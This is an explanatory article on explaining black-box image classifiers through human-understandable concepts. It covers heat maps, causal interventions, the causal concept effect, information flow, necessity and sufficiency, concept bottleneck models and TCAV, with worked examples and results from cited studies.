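# Discovering and testing the concepts behind a black-box classifier's decisions

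## What it means to explain a classifier by concepts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "plane" or "bicycle" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "diseased" for a medical scan. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output from millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret. A concept-based explanation accounts for the output in terms people already know, such as shapes, textures and parts of objects in an image, or an applicant's professional experience in a text. Researchers call a classifier a black box when they explain it from outside, by studying how its outputs depend on its inputs.

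In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-Box Model Explanation*, Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) explain why a classifier that sorts images of the letters A to F labels a particular image as E. Their explanation is that the image has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke but no right stroke. Each part of the explanation corresponds to an edit that changes the classifier's output. Erasing the bottom stroke changes it to F, erasing the middle stroke changes it to C, and adding a right stroke changes it to B.

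One of the three reasons is that something is missing from the image, so a list of what the image contains would not include it. Each edit also answers a narrower question than "why E?". The bottom stroke explains why the output is E rather than F, but not why it isn't B.

### Concepts and their variants

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function c: X → [0, 1], where X is the set of possible inputs. The value is 0 when the concept is absent, 1 when it is present, and in between when it is present to some degree. For images of letters, "has a bottom stroke" is such a function. "Night time" and "brightness above some threshold" also qualify, so a concept need not be an object or part of one.

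The definition does not mention the classifier, so a property that people recognise at once may have no influence on the output. The classifier may also depend on a property that nobody has a word for. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn of confirmation bias in *CRAFT*, because people can easily mistake a concept that makes sense to them for one that the model uses. An explanation therefore has to establish both that people can recognise the concept and that the classifier responds to it.

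A concept's presence is also separate from its appearance. A bottom stroke can be long or short and still be a bottom stroke. Tran and colleagues represent presence with a binary switch and the remaining differences with variants, which are factors that change how the letter looks but should not change the predicted class. Some variants belong to a single concept, such as the length of one stroke, while others affect the whole letter, such as the thickness of the pen. Without this separation, an explanation of E could fill up with details about stroke length that don't affect the output. The boundary is partly a choice, because a stroke that keeps shrinking eventually stops being a stroke, and the output may change along the way.

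### What a heat map leaves out

The most common way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the output. Some methods compute these scores from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how the class score changes.

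A heat map shows locations in an image. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet50, a standard network, labels "shovel". The heat map marks a region of the picture but doesn't explain the error. Their concept-based method finds two influential concepts there: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear while shoveling snow from a driveway. These concepts make the mistake understandable and suggest what to change in the picture to test the explanation.

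In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows that the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that users often want to know why the answer is a sports car and not a convertible, which conventional heat maps do not explain. Size and colour are also hard to show on a heat map because they have no location of their own. *Explaining in Style* (2021) stresses that even when a heat map identifies an area whose alteration would affect the output, it does not show how to alter it.

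Even the "where" can mislead. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) prepared three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

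Five popular heat-map methods did not show this difference. They assigned high importance to the watermark whether the network had learned to rely on it, had been trained with it as uninformative noise, or had been trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The experiment covered only five methods at their default settings, so it does not show that every heat map fails in this way. But it casts doubt on a well-known success story, in which a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and researchers took this as proof that the classifier relied on it. In the study by Clark and colleagues, changing the inputs revealed the network's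 reliance on the watermark.

Some recent methods add concepts to the map. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically discovers concepts for each class, then draws a separate map for each concept showing where it appears and how it contributes to the prediction. These maps show what the concept is as well as where it appears, but whether it drives the output is still a causal question.

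### Confounding and intervention

Most photographs of planes contain sky, so sky will be among the most common features of the images a classifier labels "plane", even if the classifier responds only to wings and fuselage. In that case, sky is a confounding concept, meaning that it correlates with the prediction in the data but does not cause it. But the classifier may also have learned to use sky as a shortcut. Counting how often sky and the label "plane" occur together cannot distinguish these two cases.

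The same difficulty arises outside image recognition. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores through race even if COMPAS never uses it. COMPAS may still use race, but her argument shows that a model can imitate a program's outputs well while relying on inputs the program does not use.

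To test whether a concept affects a classifier's decision, one can change the concept and leave the rest alone. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together. If editing the cars out of the pictures hardly changes the score for "bicycle", then cars were not a reason for the label, however strong the correlation.

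A structural causal model makes this precise. It is a list of variables with a rule for each, and the rule computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out. For an image classifier f, Goyal and colleagues use the following chain:

- concepts: (C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise)
- image: I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, further noise)
- output: f(I)

The rule h allows concepts to occur together, as planes and sky do. An intervention, written do(C₀ = 1), sets C₀ to 1 regardless of what h would have produced. This differs from selecting photographs that contain sky, which also selects more planes. Under do(sky = 1), sky appears even in pictures of kitchens and bicycles, so any change in the output is due to the sky.

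The same idea applied to one input gives a counterfactual input, the version of that image or text in which the concept has another value. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) construct it by holding all the noise terms fixed, changing the concept and recomputing everything that depends on it. In a model of job applicants where education affects work experience, changing an applicant's education would therefore also change their experience, but not their unrelated traits. Goyal and colleagues assume, more simply, that one concept can be changed while all the others stay the same, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude one another. The causal concept effect is the average change in the classifier's output over many inputs.

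A concept's effect always means its effect on the classifier's output. If removing the sky from a photograph of a plane lowers the classifier's score for "plane", the sky has an effect, even though the true label is unchanged. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) require the explanation to come from the classifier's output and not from the true classes. This principle also affects the choice of examples. Fel and colleagues gather the images that the model labels "shovel", including the wrong ones, because using only correctly labelled images would hide the biases and failures that an explanation should expose.

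### Generative models as editing tools

In the causal chain above, the step from image to output only requires running the classifier, but the step from concepts to image is hard. Nobody can write down the rule that turns "bicycle present" into pixels, and a crude substitute, such as putting a grey patch over the bicycle, produces a picture unlike anything in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare explanations based on such pictures to telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. Researchers therefore use generative models, which learn from examples to turn a code into a realistic input. Each coordinate of the code is a latent factor, and researchers hope that changing one factor alters one aspect of the image. Three kinds of generative model are in common use.

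A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder maps an image to a probability distribution over short codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The networks are trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping the codes close to a simple standard distribution, so that new codes drawn from the standard distribution yield plausible images. An image can be edited by encoding it, changing a factor in its code, and decoding the result, though the output is usually somewhat blurry.

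A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The generator turns random codes into images, the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator improves by making the discriminator fail. The images are sharp, but the basic design has no encoder, so a method that edits a given photograph must add one or search for a code that reproduces the photograph.

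A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added in varying amounts to real images. To produce an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, which a text prompt or another signal can steer. To edit an existing picture, one can add some noise to it and steer the removal. The starting noise is as large as the image, so some versions add an encoder that supplies a short code.

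All of these models learn from data with the same correlations that made intervention necessary. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a variational autoencoder may add cars when it is supposed to add only a bicycle. If the cars then change the classifier's output, that change will be wrongly attributed to the bicycle.

### How much access a method needs

Methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes access to the prediction function only, to gradients, and to complete internals.

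Black-box access in the strict sense means that the user has only the prediction function, which takes inputs and returns scores. *RISE* (2018) computes its heat maps this way, without access to the network's parameters, features or gradients. This works for any classifier, including one that a company offers only as an online service.

Gradients show whether a small change to the input would raise or lower each score. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method needs class probabilities and gradients, although their paper's title includes the term "black-box classifiers". Concept methods that use a network's internals work with its activations, the intermediate values between input and output. *CRAFT* finds its concepts in these activations.

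According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), methods that rely only on a classifier's outputs get a much weaker signal than methods with more access, and are prone to introducing irrelevant changes into the image. These changes make an explanation harder to interpret because a viewer cannot easily tell them from the change that affected the classifier's decision.

### Classifiers that predict through concepts

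Everything so far assumes that the classifier has already been built. A concept bottleneck model is instead designed to use concepts from the start. It first predicts a set of concepts from the input and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A bottleneck model for letters would estimate "bottom stroke", "middle stroke" and "right stroke" and pass only those values to a simple final stage, often a weighted sum. If it wrongly reported a right stroke, a user could correct that value and get a new prediction without retraining the model. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the intermediate concepts as "ideally" understandable to humans, but in practice they may not be.

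Rudin argues for building interpretable models whenever the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation cannot agree perfectly with a black box, because it would then equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. She also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns.

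For images, the loss of accuracy has been harder to avoid. Bottleneck models traditionally need a complete list of concepts in advance, and they are less accurate when the list doesn't capture enough for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to represent each concept with a vector instead of a single value. This restores accuracy, but information that no one can interpret leaks through the bottleneck along with the concept.

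*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage as the information about the class that a predicted concept contains beyond what the true concept would contain. It found that some models predicted both concepts and classes accurately but still leaked information, and that their concepts often depended on the wrong parts of the image. Concepts with graded values leaked more than strict yes-or-no concepts, but models with strict concepts were harder to train and often less accurate. Because an internal value labelled "right stroke" may not track right strokes, a model built from named concepts needs much the same tests as an explanation added afterwards.

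## Measuring how much a concept changes the output

### Average and individual effects

An intervention on a concept gives two outputs to compare, one with the concept and one without it. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average difference between them. For a classifier f and a concept C that changes from c to c′, it is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E denotes the average over inputs X. Goyal and colleagues introduced the name in 2019 for a quantity that statisticians call the average treatment effect. If f(X) is the probability that the classifier gives to "plane", a CaCE of 0.3 for sky means that adding sky raises this probability by 30 percentage points on average. A classifier with several classes has one CaCE per class, and these add up to zero, because one class can only gain the probability that others lose.

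The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, makes the same comparison for a single input x. If ε stands for all the noise terms that produced x, then

ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x).

The first term is the output on the counterfactual input. Nobody knows ε outside a simulation, so *CEBaB* (2022), which studies text classifiers, treats the ICaCE as theoretical and uses an empirical estimate in practice. A person or a generative model edits x to produce x′, and the estimate is f(x′) − f(x). Averaging these differences over a dataset gives an estimate of the CaCE. Running the classifier adds no error to these estimates, so their accuracy depends on the edits and the number of inputs averaged.

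### How far correlation strays from the effect

To find out whether scores without interventions come close to the CaCE, Goyal and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true effect. In their simplest dataset, each image shows one red or green bar. The classifier labels the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour. They could measure the effect of colour exactly by recolouring each bar, without changing its position or width, and comparing the outputs. In a more realistic dataset, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because they are easy to confuse, and the classifier did not use the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

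They compared the true effect with two scores that rely on correlation. One, the CaCE formula without the interventions, is the average output on images with the concept minus the average output on images without it. The other, TCAV, is the share of images for which pushing the network's internal activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score.

| Images | How often the concept appears in each class | True effect | Estimate from a generative model | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
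|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The 0.21 in the top row reflects the make-up of the dataset. If the classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars are horizontal and 40% of the green ones are. A classifier that uses only orientation and is always right would therefore have an average output for "horizontal" that differs by 0.2 between the colours, even though recolouring a bar would not change its output.

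When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour. The CaCE was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network relied on colour. A TCAV score is a share of images and the CaCE is a change in probability, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But a TCAV score of 1.0 for a colour that the network ignores would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of importance.

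The estimates in the fourth column come from a variational autoencoder that receives the concept and the class label as extra inputs. Goyal and colleagues drew a random code, decoded it once with the concept and once without, and compared the classifier's outputs on the two pictures. On handwritten digits in 13 colours, the true effect ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, and these estimates were within about 0.003 of it. The difference without intervention ranged from 0.118 to 0.154.

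Explaining a given photograph requires encoding it first, and the results were worse with this step. When the researchers encoded real images and flipped the concept, they estimated an effect of 0.30 for the bars, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.35 for the rooms, where it was 0.69. The encoded estimates looked much better on photographs of celebrities, but no true effect was available for comparison. The reference values came instead from StarGAN, another generative model, so the agreement could partly reflect errors that both models share.

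Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and a made-up concept assigned at random should have almost none. On the digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the random concept had an effect of 0.003. An estimator that fails these checks is probably wrong, but one that passes may still confuse two real concepts that occur together.

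### Information flow

A different kind of measure expresses influence as information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use information flow, which Ay and Polani defined in 2008. For a factor U and an outcome V it is

I(U → V) = Σᵤ p(u) Σᵥ p(v | do(u)) log [ p(v | do(u)) / Σᵤ′ p(u′) p(v | do(u′)) ].

The numerator inside the logarithm is the probability of outcome v after someone sets the factor to u. The denominator is the probability of v averaged over all the settings. If every setting gives the same outcome probabilities, the ratio is always 1 and the flow is zero. With base-2 logarithms, the flow is in bits. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) interprets the formula as a randomised experiment. An experimenter sets the factor at random with probabilities p(u), and the flow is the mutual information between the setting and the outcome.

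Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, whether or not one causes the other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that information flow becomes mutual information when the interventions are removed from its formula. The interventions cut the factor off from its own causes, which eliminates any relationship due to confounding. If a classifier doesn't use sky, the information flow from sky to the output "plane" is zero, even if their mutual information is large.

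The two quantities coincide when the factor has no causes in the model. If nothing in the model determines U, an intervention has no incoming arrows to cut, and no common cause can link U to the outcome by another route. Inputs in which someone set U to u then have the same distribution as inputs in which U happened to equal u, so p(v | do(u)) = p(v | u). The denominator becomes Σᵤ′ p(u′) p(v | u′), which is p(v), and the whole expression becomes

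I(U → V) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ] = I(U; V).

This equality is useful because we can estimate mutual information using only samples from a generative model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues build a model whose latent factors are independent and have no causes, which lets them use information flow as a training objective. They caution that the causal interpretation depends on this choice of model, since mutual information generally measures correlation. Tran and colleagues object to the independence assumption. The letter E, for example, has both a middle and a bottom stroke, so these concepts occur together in the data, and a calculation that treats them as independent may misjudge their influence.

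### Two worked examples

For example, a classifier might have to choose between the letters E and F, with a switch that adds the bottom stroke. The classifier gives E a probability of 0.9 with the stroke and 0.1 without it, so the causal concept effect (CaCE) of the stroke is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

To compute the information flow, we treat the output as a label drawn with these probabilities. Averaged over both settings, E and F are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Once the setting is known, one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The flow is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It would be the same if the stroke lowered the probability of E from 0.9 to 0.1, so it doesn't indicate whether the stroke makes E more or less likely.

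Information flow also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of the letters had the stroke, the same calculation would give about 0.025 bits, although adding the stroke to a letter would change the output exactly as before. A low information flow can therefore mean that a concept has little effect or that it is rare. *Direct and Indirect Effects* notes that it is also hard to state a concise causal question that information flow answers. The CaCE is easier to interpret because it measures how much the output changes, on average, when the concept changes.

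The second example has two independent switches, A and B, each on half the time. The classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). If A is set to on, the output is 1 when B is off, which is half the time. If A is set to off, the output is 1 when B is on, which is also half the time. The CaCE of A is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and by symmetry the CaCE of B is also 0.

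Yet each switch matters on every input. Turning A on changes the output from 0 to 1 if B is off, an individual effect of +1, and from 1 to 0 if B is on, an individual effect of −1, so the effects cancel in the average. The information flow from A alone is also zero, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way A is set. The dependence appears only in the joint flow from A and B, which is 1 bit because the two settings determine an output that is otherwise completely uncertain.

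The joint flow does not show how the bit divides between the switches, and researchers disagree on whether information flow can show this. One option is to hold B fixed while A varies, which gives 1 bit for A in this example. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses an exclusive-or to argue against this solution. If A is nearly always a copy of B, fixing B nearly fixes A, so the flow from A to the output approaches zero even though the classifier's rule is unchanged. The measure is affected by the relation between the two causes, which would be a problem for concepts that nearly always occur together, like the strokes of a letter.

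### Where information flow detects more than an average

One argument for using information flow instead of average effects fails for a single binary switch and a set of class probabilities. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject average effects because these capture only changes in the mean, whereas information flow captures every kind of dependence. Tran and colleagues give the same reason for using information flow with binary switches.

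Let p₁ be the list of class probabilities after turning the switch on, p₀ the list after turning it off, and q the share of the time that it is on. The CaCEs for the classes are the entries of p₁ − p₀. The information flow can be rewritten as

q · D(p₁ ‖ m) + (1 − q) · D(p₀ ‖ m), with m = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. If all the CaCEs are zero, then p₁ and p₀ both equal m and the flow is zero. Conversely, if the flow is zero and the switch takes both values some of the time, p₁ and p₀ must both equal m, so every CaCE is zero. A class label has no properties beyond the probabilities of the classes, and an average over the label already contains them all.

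Information flow does have an advantage when a factor has more than two values. Suppose a factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the probabilities of some class at these values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Comparing the two ends gives an average effect of zero, while the information flow is about 0.48 bits. However, comparing either end with the middle would also reveal the effect. In the exclusive-or example, the result depends on whether one intervenes on the switches singly or jointly. Average effects also detect the dependence if one sets both switches. With B held off, turning A on raises the output by 1.

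A concept can also change the classifier's confidence without changing its average output. For example, the score might be 0.5 on every image without the concept, while with the concept it is 0 on half the images and 1 on the other half. The CaCE and the information flow to the label are then both zero. Only the information flow to the score itself would be above zero, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't use that quantity.

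### Necessity and sufficiency

An average also merges two questions that people tend to keep apart when they explain something: would the result have failed to occur without the cause, and would the cause have been enough to bring it about? *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines a probability for each. For the bottom stroke and the label E they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** among images that have the stroke and receive the label E, the share that would lose the label if the stroke were absent.
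- **Probability of sufficiency:** among images that lack the stroke and do not receive the label E, the share that would gain the label if the stroke were present.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** among all images, the share that would receive the label E with the stroke and would not receive it without the stroke.

In the exclusive-or example, the CaCE of A is zero, but the probabilities of necessity and of sufficiency are both 1. If A is on and the output is 1, B must be off, so turning A off changes the output to 0. If A is off and the output is 0, B must also be off, so turning A on changes the output to 1. The probability that A is both necessary and sufficient is 0.5, because turning A on changes the output from 0 to 1 for half the inputs and from 1 to 0 for the other half. In general, for a yes-or-no output, the CaCE is the share of inputs for which turning the concept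 on changes the output from 0 to 1, minus the share for which it changes the output from 1 to 0.

The CaCE therefore can never exceed the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives the full bounds on this probability, which Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. If a classifier labels 90% of images E when they have the bottom stroke and 10% when they don't, the probability of necessity and sufficiency lies between 0.8 and 0.9. In the exclusive-or example it lies between 0 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.5.

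Medical researchers need such bounds because they cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A classifier can process both the original and the edited version of an image, so anyone who can make the right edit can count the images for which the output changes. The count is uncertain if the right edit is unknown, as it is when one concept affects others.

### When concepts cause one another

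*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) studies this situation with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "young", "grey hair" and "glasses". One of the classifiers it explains decides whether a person is young. In the paper's causal model, age affects grey hair and glasses, so setting "young" to false makes both more likely. The concept "young" therefore has a direct and a total effect on the classifier's output. The direct effect is the change in output when the face ages but hair and glasses stay the same. The total effect also includes the effect of age-related changes in hair and glasses.

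Their framework consists of the classifier, a causal model of the concepts, and a generator that turns concept values into an image. Its central measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that changing a concept would change the label of a given photograph. To calculate it for "young", they set the concept to false and use the causal model to work out how likely each combination of grey hair and glasses would then be for the person in the photograph. The generator, StarGAN, produces an image for each combination, and the classifier labels it. The probability of sufficiency is the total probability of the combinations whose images the classifier labels as old.

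In one example, the classifier labelled a woman as young. When StarGAN aged her face without adding grey hair or glasses, the label stayed the same. It changed to old when the picture also had grey hair, glasses or both. The direct effect is therefore zero. Under the causal model, the probability that she would have had at least one of these features if she had been old is 0.121, so the total effect is 0.121.

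Across the people in the test set whom the classifier labelled as young, the probability that a single change would turn the label to old was as follows:

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Set "young" to false | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58% of the men but only 18% of the women. It was sufficient for 81% of the men who wore glasses, though there were only 43 of them. A developer might investigate these differences as a possible sign of bias. However, Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that poor image quality may have contributed to the changed labels. The pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, presumably because CelebA has few grey-haired people.

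For "young", the total effect over the whole group is only slightly larger than the direct effect (0.972 against 0.966), because ageing the face alone nearly always changes the label. The gap was larger for a second classifier, which labels people as attractive or unattractive. Adding makeup to young women it had labelled unattractive changed the label with probability 0.410 in total and 0.353 through the direct effect alone. In the causal model, the difference comes from makeup's influence on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

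Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because a concept's direct effect depends on which other concepts are on the list. All the influence of "young" counts as direct if it is the only concept listed, but none does if the list also contains every visible sign of age. The total effect is the same in both cases. This is a good reason to be wary of a direct effect reported alone, but the total effect mixes a fact about the classifier with facts about how people age. If a classifier responded only to grey hair, and grey hair were on the list, "young" would have a total effect but no direct one. Someone who wants to know which features the classifier uses needs to see that difference.

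The causal model is also partly guesswork. Bjøru and colleagues learned its arrows from CelebA, using a large language model to choose their direction, and imposed some constraints by hand. They then chose rules that fitted the data. The fitted rule for grey hair implies that about 77% of people will not have it at any age, which may suit pictures of celebrities but lowers the total effect of age. To show how much depends on such choices, they also calculated the range of answers from all rules compatible with the arrows and the data. The range for the woman in the example was 0.121 to 0.138. They warn that for rare combinations it can stretch from 0 to 1, so that two models that fit the data equally well give opposite explanations. Even incomplete knowledge of the causes can narrow such ranges, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) studies how to use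 it.

Bjøru and colleagues also used the attractiveness classifier for a comparison with TCAV. According to TCAV, arched eyebrows pushed the score towards "attractive" for 99.5% of the women and 97.7% of the men. But the probability that adding them would change the label, their sufficiency, was only 0.034 for women and 0.003 for men. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that arched eyebrows go along with other features in the data and that TCAV picks these up. Another reason is that TCAV counts any upward push, whereas sufficiency requires the label to change. Since the true effects are unknown, the experiment cannot establish which explanation of the gap is right.

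The edits may also change more than the intended concept. StarGAN treats age as either young or old, so when it edits a youngish person's hair or nose, it may make the whole face look younger. For someone close to the decision boundary, this alone could change the label, and the hair or nose would wrongly appear to be the cause.

### Learning the graph along with the explanation

A graph of concepts can also be part of a second model that imitates the classifier. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains this model to predict both the classifier's score and a set of named concepts. The model's structure follows a causal graph that ends in the score. Experts can draw the graph, or a causal discovery algorithm can infer it from patterns of dependence in the data. People still have to name the concepts and provide labels for training. Once trained, the model explains the score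 for each input in a single pass and needs no generator of realistic inputs.

The method was tested on a classifier that recognises warblers among 11,788 photographs of birds, and on classifiers that detect fraud in about 5.5 million online purchases. In one fraud case, the graph shows that "suspicious device" contributed most to the score. It also shows that the lack of a good customer history made several other warning signs more likely, a link that a plain list of contributions would omit.

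Closeness of imitation is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the model's score and the classifier's. The best versions reached about 98.8% for birds and 99.3% for fraud, compared with 93.9% and 96.2% for a concept bottleneck trained to imitate the same classifiers. However, those versions receive the classifier's score as an input when they set the strengths of the arrows, which makes that score easier to reproduce. The versions with fixed strengths reached about 94% and 97%, close to the bottleneck's results. The models predicted the concepts correctly only about 75% of the time for birds and 82% for fraud.

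Moreira and colleagues measure a concept's influence by setting it to present or absent in the imitating model and recording the change in the score. They call this the total concept effect, but they leave the other concept predictions fixed, so by the usual definition it is a direct effect. A more basic limitation is that they intervene only on the imitating model, not on the classifier. Rudin objected to ProPublica's model of COMPAS because two models can produce nearly the same scores for different reasons, and that objection applies here too. If a concept merely accompanies a high score in the data, a discovery algorithm may mistakenly draw an arrow from the concept to the score, and the two models' scores could still agree closely.

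### The smallest sets of concepts that settle an output

All the results so far concern changes to one concept at a time, which can miss a concept's effect when another concept can substitute for it. For example, a classifier might label an image "ship" if it detects either a hull or open water. In an image with both, erasing only one leaves the label unchanged, so each concept has an individual effect of zero, even though erasing both changes the label.

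*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the prediction when all the other concepts on the list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while all the other concepts stay. Neither kind of set may contain a superfluous concept. For the ship, {hull} and {water} are both abductive explanations, and {hull, water} is the only contrastive one.

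Checking whether a set is sufficient would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts, and 100 concepts have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. If the prediction stays the same when all the other concepts are erased at once, it must then stay the same when only some of them are erased, so one run is enough. They present evidence for the assumption in their networks, but it fails for the exclusive-or classifier, which outputs 0 when both switches are on. Erasing both leaves the output at 0, and restoring one changes it to 1.

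The method erases concepts from a network's internal activations rather than editing images. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space. Averaging CLIP's representations of several captions about a harbour, for instance, gives a direction for "harbour". A linear map carries the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, an algorithm removes the unwanted directions, and another map carries the result back so the classifier can finish its computation. Canizales and colleagues' erasure procedure leaves in place any part of the activations that the list of concepts does not cover. A "sufficient" set of concepts is therefore sufficient together with that remainder, and the edited activations may not correspond to any possible picture.

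They applied this to image classifiers for everyday objects and satellite photographs, with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. "Harbour" alone was enough to keep the label "ship" for some images, and "forest" alone was enough for "deer". Both concepts describe the surroundings rather than the object, so the classifiers may be relying on a shortcut. With one combination of algorithms, the average correctly labelled car had about 548 sufficient sets of concepts, so it is hard to single out one reason for a label.

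A few explanations nevertheless applied to many images. In each of the four groups of images that the paper examines most closely, such as cats that a network labelled correctly, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one of the erasure procedures. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. The groups included only images whose label stayed the same after processing with no concept erased, so the figures do not describe every image the classifiers handled.

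Canizales and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each class. Most explanations contained relevant concepts, but many also contained irrelevant ones. For satellite images of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations included the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". For ships, one combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". CLIP was itself the classifier in these examples, so a bad map between two networks cannot explain them. The direction that CLIP associates with "coal" may also represent something visible in fields, such as dark ground. If so, the erasure did change something the classifier responds to, but "coal" was the wrong word for it.

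## Finding concepts in a network's internal activations

Canizales and colleagues took concept directions from CLIP's representations of words. Directions can also come from example pictures or from patterns in the classifier's own activations. These methods split the classifier f at one layer. The part before the split, h, turns an input x into a list of activations z, and the part after it, g, turns z into class scores, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The methods need access to z, and many also need the gradients of g.

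### A direction learned from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by examples. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network turns them all into activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes in an image x is the directional derivative

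S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

which is positive if a small step from h(x) along v raises the score. The method is called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), and the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore relearn each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

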